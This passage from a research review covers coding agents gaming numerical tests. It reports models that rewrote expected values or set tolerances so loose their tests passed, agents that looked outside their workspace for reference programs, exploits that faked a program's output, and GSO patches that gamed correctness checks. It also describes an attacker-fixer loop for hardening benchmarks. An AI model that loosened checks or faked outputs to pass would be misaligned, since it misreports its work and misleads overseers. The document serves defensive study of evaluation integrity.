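In one run, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its own wrong answer. Its tests then passed, but the program failed three of the benchmark's five checks. In another run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna set an absolute tolerance larger than the displacement it was testing, so an answer of zero would have passed. That program failed all six of its benchmark checks. Neither case shows that the model meant to deceive anyone.

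The 12.0% corresponds to 30 runs, or about 3% of all submissions. The true share could be higher, because nobody examined the successful runs for the same behaviour. The classification is also uncertain, because the three models that first read the records gave identical labels in only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest.

Some tests run a program without comparing anything, so they pass unless it crashes. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) looked for these missing checks in 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents. They warn that checking only whether a change includes tests will overestimate how well it is tested.

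### Giving the tests to a second agent

Hamdi and colleagues also tried separating the two jobs. A coder wrote the program, and a tester wrote tests from the task description and decided when to submit. The tester could run the compiled program but not read its source code. It kept its tests from one version to the next and told the coder only which tests had failed and what might be wrong.

Six of 85 submissions failed when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, and 10 failed when the roles were reversed. The estimated chance that three attempts in a row would succeed was 88.8% for the first pairing, versus 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote a program in one go.

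This comparison does not isolate the benefit of a separate tester, because Astra and Fable working alone could not run any code, while the pairs could run and revise theirs many times. A fairer test would let one agent do both jobs with the same tools and budget.

The tester could also rewrite or delete its own tests, so the arrangement does not rule out loosening, but the agent that writes the program no longer sets the standard for accepting it. Skill at writing code also differs from skill at writing tests. When the researchers measured the two separately, Fable was the best model at writing programs, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 82.6% of Astra's.

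### How people loosen tests

People also loosen comparisons. Shi estimates about 2.5 loosenings for every tightening in GPU kernel libraries, based on an automatic search of test code. The search found 125 apparent loosenings and 70 apparent tightenings. In random samples of 40 each, 35 of the loosenings and 25 of the tightenings were genuine. Scaling the counts by these rates gives about 109 loosenings and 44 tightenings.

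Many of those loosenings may have been justified, since the usual defaults reject many correct kernels, but some of the new limits are hard to defend, such as the atol of 10,000 in one of Liger's tests. No comparable ratio exists for agents. The 12% from Hamdi and colleagues is a share of failed runs, so we can't tell from it whether agents loosen tests more readily than people do. Agents can loosen tests faster, though, and a person reviewing hundreds of changes a day may not notice one altered number.

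A tolerance can also be looser than it looks. *sft-wick* (2026), which presents a physics package, describes a common Python testing function that never enforces a limit tighter than 10⁻¹² unless the programmer sets an absolute tolerance. If the expected value is 10⁻¹³ and the test requires agreement within one part in a million, the function accepts zero. The package's developers measured the tolerance each check actually enforced and found that, in earlier releases, this problem had weakened 22 checks. Two others could not fail, though the program's results turned out to be right in both cases. An automatic test now rejects any new check with this weakness.

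### Attacking the tests on purpose

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, searched 1,968 command-line tasks for agents to find exploits before others could use them. They gave three leading models only the task description and an instruction to pass without solving the task. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). This measures how many tasks an agent could exploit if it tried, not how often agents do so in ordinary use.

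One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and the test read the resolutions from the output of a standard program. Some agents replaced that program with a script that printed the expected text. The comparison was exact, but these agents controlled the output being compared.

To repair such tests, the researchers use three agents in turn:

1. An attacker tries to pass without solving the task. It may read the test's code, which helps it find exploits that a stronger model might find without reading it.
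2. A fixer changes the test to block the exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the system discards the fixer's change.

The loop repeats until the attacker stops succeeding or the budget runs out. Fixes for code that many tasks share go into a common store, so the fixers do not have to rediscover them.

On KernelBench, the repaired test cut the success rate of known exploits from 62% to zero, but it also rejected every honest solution. The fixer had blocked PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code, which honest solutions use. To save computing time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution that never used this function, so it still passed. After the researchers had a model relax two of the defences, 92% to 98% of honest attempts passed and the exploits still failed.

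The results were more mixed on Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, although the solver there was a real agent. The success rate of a stronger model's unaided attacks fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, but the pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation. This stopped programs that falsely reported success, but it also rejected legitimate solutions that used a slightly different formula.

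The KernelBench result provides little evidence about numeric tolerances. The defences that the researchers list mostly protect the timer, separate the two programs and make the random inputs unpredictable, and none tightens the tolerance. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it appeared at least 12 times as fast as the reference, partly to exclude some TF32 kernels that they considered inaccurate but arguably legitimate. They also evaluated the defences on a single matrix multiplication, which could not reveal a weakness specific to tiny outputs such as those of softmax.

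The same method could test a tolerance if the attacker tried to produce the largest error that still passes and the honest solutions included several correct kernels that round differently.

### How much of the GSO figure concerns output comparison

The GSO benchmark tests whether models can make real software libraries faster. Its developers had GPT-5 read each patch several times and vote on whether it gamed the benchmark. On average, they classed about 30% of attempts as hacks, and 18% were hacks that passed the correctness tests. Only 1% to 5% also reached the speed required for full credit.

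The developers do not say how many of these involved wrong output, but they describe four cases:

| What the patch did | Why it passed |
|---|---|
| Made Python load another copy of the library | The tests ran the wrong program |
| Replaced a function with a table of answers for one number format | Its answers were correct |
| Checked three row numbers to decide whether a whole list was consecutive | No test used a list that exposed the mistake |
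| Deleted the code that lets users save certain objects | No test tried to save one |

The last two patches broke the software, and better inputs or a comparison of the saved objects would have revealed the fault. None of the four cases involved a comparator checking a wrong value and accepting it. The 18% is therefore only an upper limit on failures of output comparison, and the share due to loose tolerances or normalisation is probably much smaller.

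### Working rules

**Evaluators should finalize the comparator before the candidate exists.** They should keep the tolerance, expected outputs and comparison code where the agent cannot change them, and run the final test from that copy. They should also keep the reference program out of the agent's reach. In early runs by Hamdi and colleagues, some agents searched outside their workspace for the reference programs.

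**The tests should run on the version the agent submits.** One of the systems Hamdi and colleagues used accepted a submission if the agent's latest run had ended with exit code zero, even if that run had tested an earlier version. That system accounted for 14 of the 15 cases in which an agent submitted an untested change.

Each loosening of the comparator needs a justification beyond a failing test. The requesting agent should identify a program that the current rule wrongly rejects and show, preferably with a float64 reference, that the program is correct. It should also report how many planted faults the looser rule would miss. Someone other than the requesting agent should approve the change, separately from the new program. The same applies to new expected outputs.

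**It helps to record how much of the tolerance each program uses.** If correct programs use 2% and a new one uses 90%, the new program may have taken a shortcut even though it passes.

**Implausible gains need review before they are rewarded.** Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time the hardware could take to do the required arithmetic and move the data, and investigate any kernel that beats it. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes a stricter training rule that treats abnormal speedups as failures. Investigating is fairer when there is time, because the calculated limit may be wrong or the kernel may exploit a real pattern in the data. But this check catches only extreme cases, since a precision downgrade that makes a kernel 1.8 times as fast looks like ordinary optimization.
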